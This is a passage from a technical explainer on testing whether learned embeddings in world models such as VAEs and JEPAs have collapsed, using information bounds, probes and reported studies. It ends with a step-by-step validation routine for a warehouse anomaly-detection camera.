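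$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(T_x\Vert\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_c T_x(c)\ln\frac{T_x(c)}{\bar T(c)}+\sum_c\bar T(c)\ln\frac{\bar T(c)}{\alpha(c)} .$$

The first term is the mutual information $I_T$ between the input and the teacher's group, and it does not depend on the student. The second, $\mathrm{KL}(\bar T\Vert\alpha)$, is never negative and is zero when $\alpha=\bar T$. The best constant student therefore outputs the teacher's average, and its loss is $I_T$. Any student with a loss below $I_T$ must vary with the input, and so must the code, since it is the student's only source of information.

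For example, if the teacher gives half the inputs the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and $I_T$ is 0.368. A student loss of 0.2 is below $I_T$, which proves that the code is not constant.

In practice, Zhang et al. require the loss to be at least 0.1 below $I_T$, to allow for finite data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, models trained to match the teacher exceeded this requirement by 5.02 on average. Without the matching term, the average margin was −0.02, and restoring the term in those collapsed models raised it to 5.03.

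Passing the test rules out collapse, but failing it does not prove collapse, because the student may have been poorly trained. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary VAE fell short by 4.10, although all 64 units of its code were active and its student still varied somewhat with the input.

Passing this test shows little more than that the code varies. For example, if a teacher sorts photographs into two equally common groups, indoors and outdoors, a code that holds only that distinction passes. Codes with dimensional collapse and codes from lazy encoders can both pass, and the variation may be too small for a distance-based score to use.

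For a JEPA, a probe gives the same guarantee with less work. If the embedding were constant, a probe for a numerical quantity could do no better than always guess the mean, which gives an $R^2$ of at most 0 on held-out data. A clearly positive $R^2$ there therefore proves that the embedding isn't constant. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable*, a probe on the collapsed model located the object that the agent controls with an error of 163 pixels, only slightly better than the error of about 165 from always guessing the mean position.

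### Validation loss and control returns

Measurements made during training take less effort than these tests, but they can miss a collapse in performance. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a model on recorded games of LunarLander, in which a player lands a spacecraft, and then had a planner use the model to play. In one run, the average score peaked at +153 after 310 epochs and collapsed after epoch 380, while the loss on held-out recordings kept improving.

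The game scores collapsed here, not the embeddings. The model also has to reconstruct its observations, so unlike a JEPA without safeguards, it cannot lower its loss by making every embedding the same. Smolyanskiy and Shock suspect that the failure arises over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions, which the recorded data do not contain.

Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign among 108 summaries of 27 measurements, including prediction errors at several horizons and the ranks of matrices derived from the model. None passed a test that accounted for the number of candidates. The most promising one correlated at 0.82 with the outcome across the original runs, but at −0.17 and −0.09 with two measures of the outcome in 12 new runs. An earlier version of the study had proposed a different measure based on a single run, and they withdrew that claim. Anyone who proposes effective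 rank as a warning sign should likewise test it on new training runs.

The same program produced a collapsed model with five of eight random seeds. With one seed, the model collapsed when trained on one type of graphics processor but not on another. A model retrained with the same settings may therefore fail tests that the first one passed.

### A checking routine for one monitor

Suppose a warehouse camera uses a model like LeWorldModel. The operator has 900 normal recordings from different days and wants alarms for forklifts in the pedestrian lane and for objects on the conveyor belt. The tests below start with the embeddings and end with the alarm decisions.

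1. **Split the recordings.** Use 300 to fit probes, 300 to set the threshold and 300 for the final test. The model should not have trained on any of them.
2. **Measure the spectrum.** Compute effective rank, total variance and the length of the mean vector at the encoder, the projector and the predictor, both over all frames and within recordings. Compare the results with the last version that passed the whole routine.
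3. **Probe named variables.** Fit probes for the positions of forklifts and people and for the speed of the belt, using the projector's output and the predictor's forecasts.
4. **Compare edited versions.** Give 50 recordings three endings: the original, one with the event, and one with a pasted patch of floor. Check that the event moves the embedding more than the patch does and that it has the highest score.
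5. **Fix the threshold.** Choose it from the second set of recordings, at the false-alarm rate that staff can tolerate, and do not change it afterwards.
6. **Inject anomalies.** Add one event of each kind to a copy of each of the 300 test recordings. Count the misses, and count the false alarms on the unedited originals.
7. **Run a simpler rival.** Score the same clips by distance to the nearest normal embeddings.

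Suppose the alarm catches all 300 forklifts but misses 90 of 300 spanners. The miss rate for similar forklift events is then at most about 1%, and for spanners it is around 30%. The earlier steps help to find the cause of the missed spanners:

| What the operator finds | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The spanner moves the embedding no more than the pasted floor does | Encoder | Training data or training loss |
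| The nearest-neighbour score catches the spanner, but the surprise score does not | Score or predictor | Weight the directions differently, or retrain the predictor |
| The surprise score rises in every pair, but too little to cross the threshold | Threshold | Use separate baselines for each camera, shift or type of scene |

In the first case, lowering the threshold would add false alarms without catching more spanners. If the embedding and the score both respond strongly in the edited pairs but the live alarm does not go off, the operator should check the software that connects them.

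The operator has to repeat the whole routine after any change to the weights, including retraining with the same settings. After a change of graphics processor, number format or software library, the operator needs to repeat at least the spectrum check and the injected-anomaly test, because rounding can differ. Moving the camera, changing the lights or adding equipment changes what counts as normal, so the operator needs new recordings, a new threshold and a new final test.

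Between full checks, the system can replay a small stored set of normal and edited clips every day. Their scores should match the original ones almost exactly, so a larger difference points to a fault in the software or hardware. The stored clips cannot reveal gradual changes in the scene, so staff should also check the scores on recent normal footage each week. When staff find an incident that the alarm missed, they should add that kind of event to the injected anomalies before the next full check.
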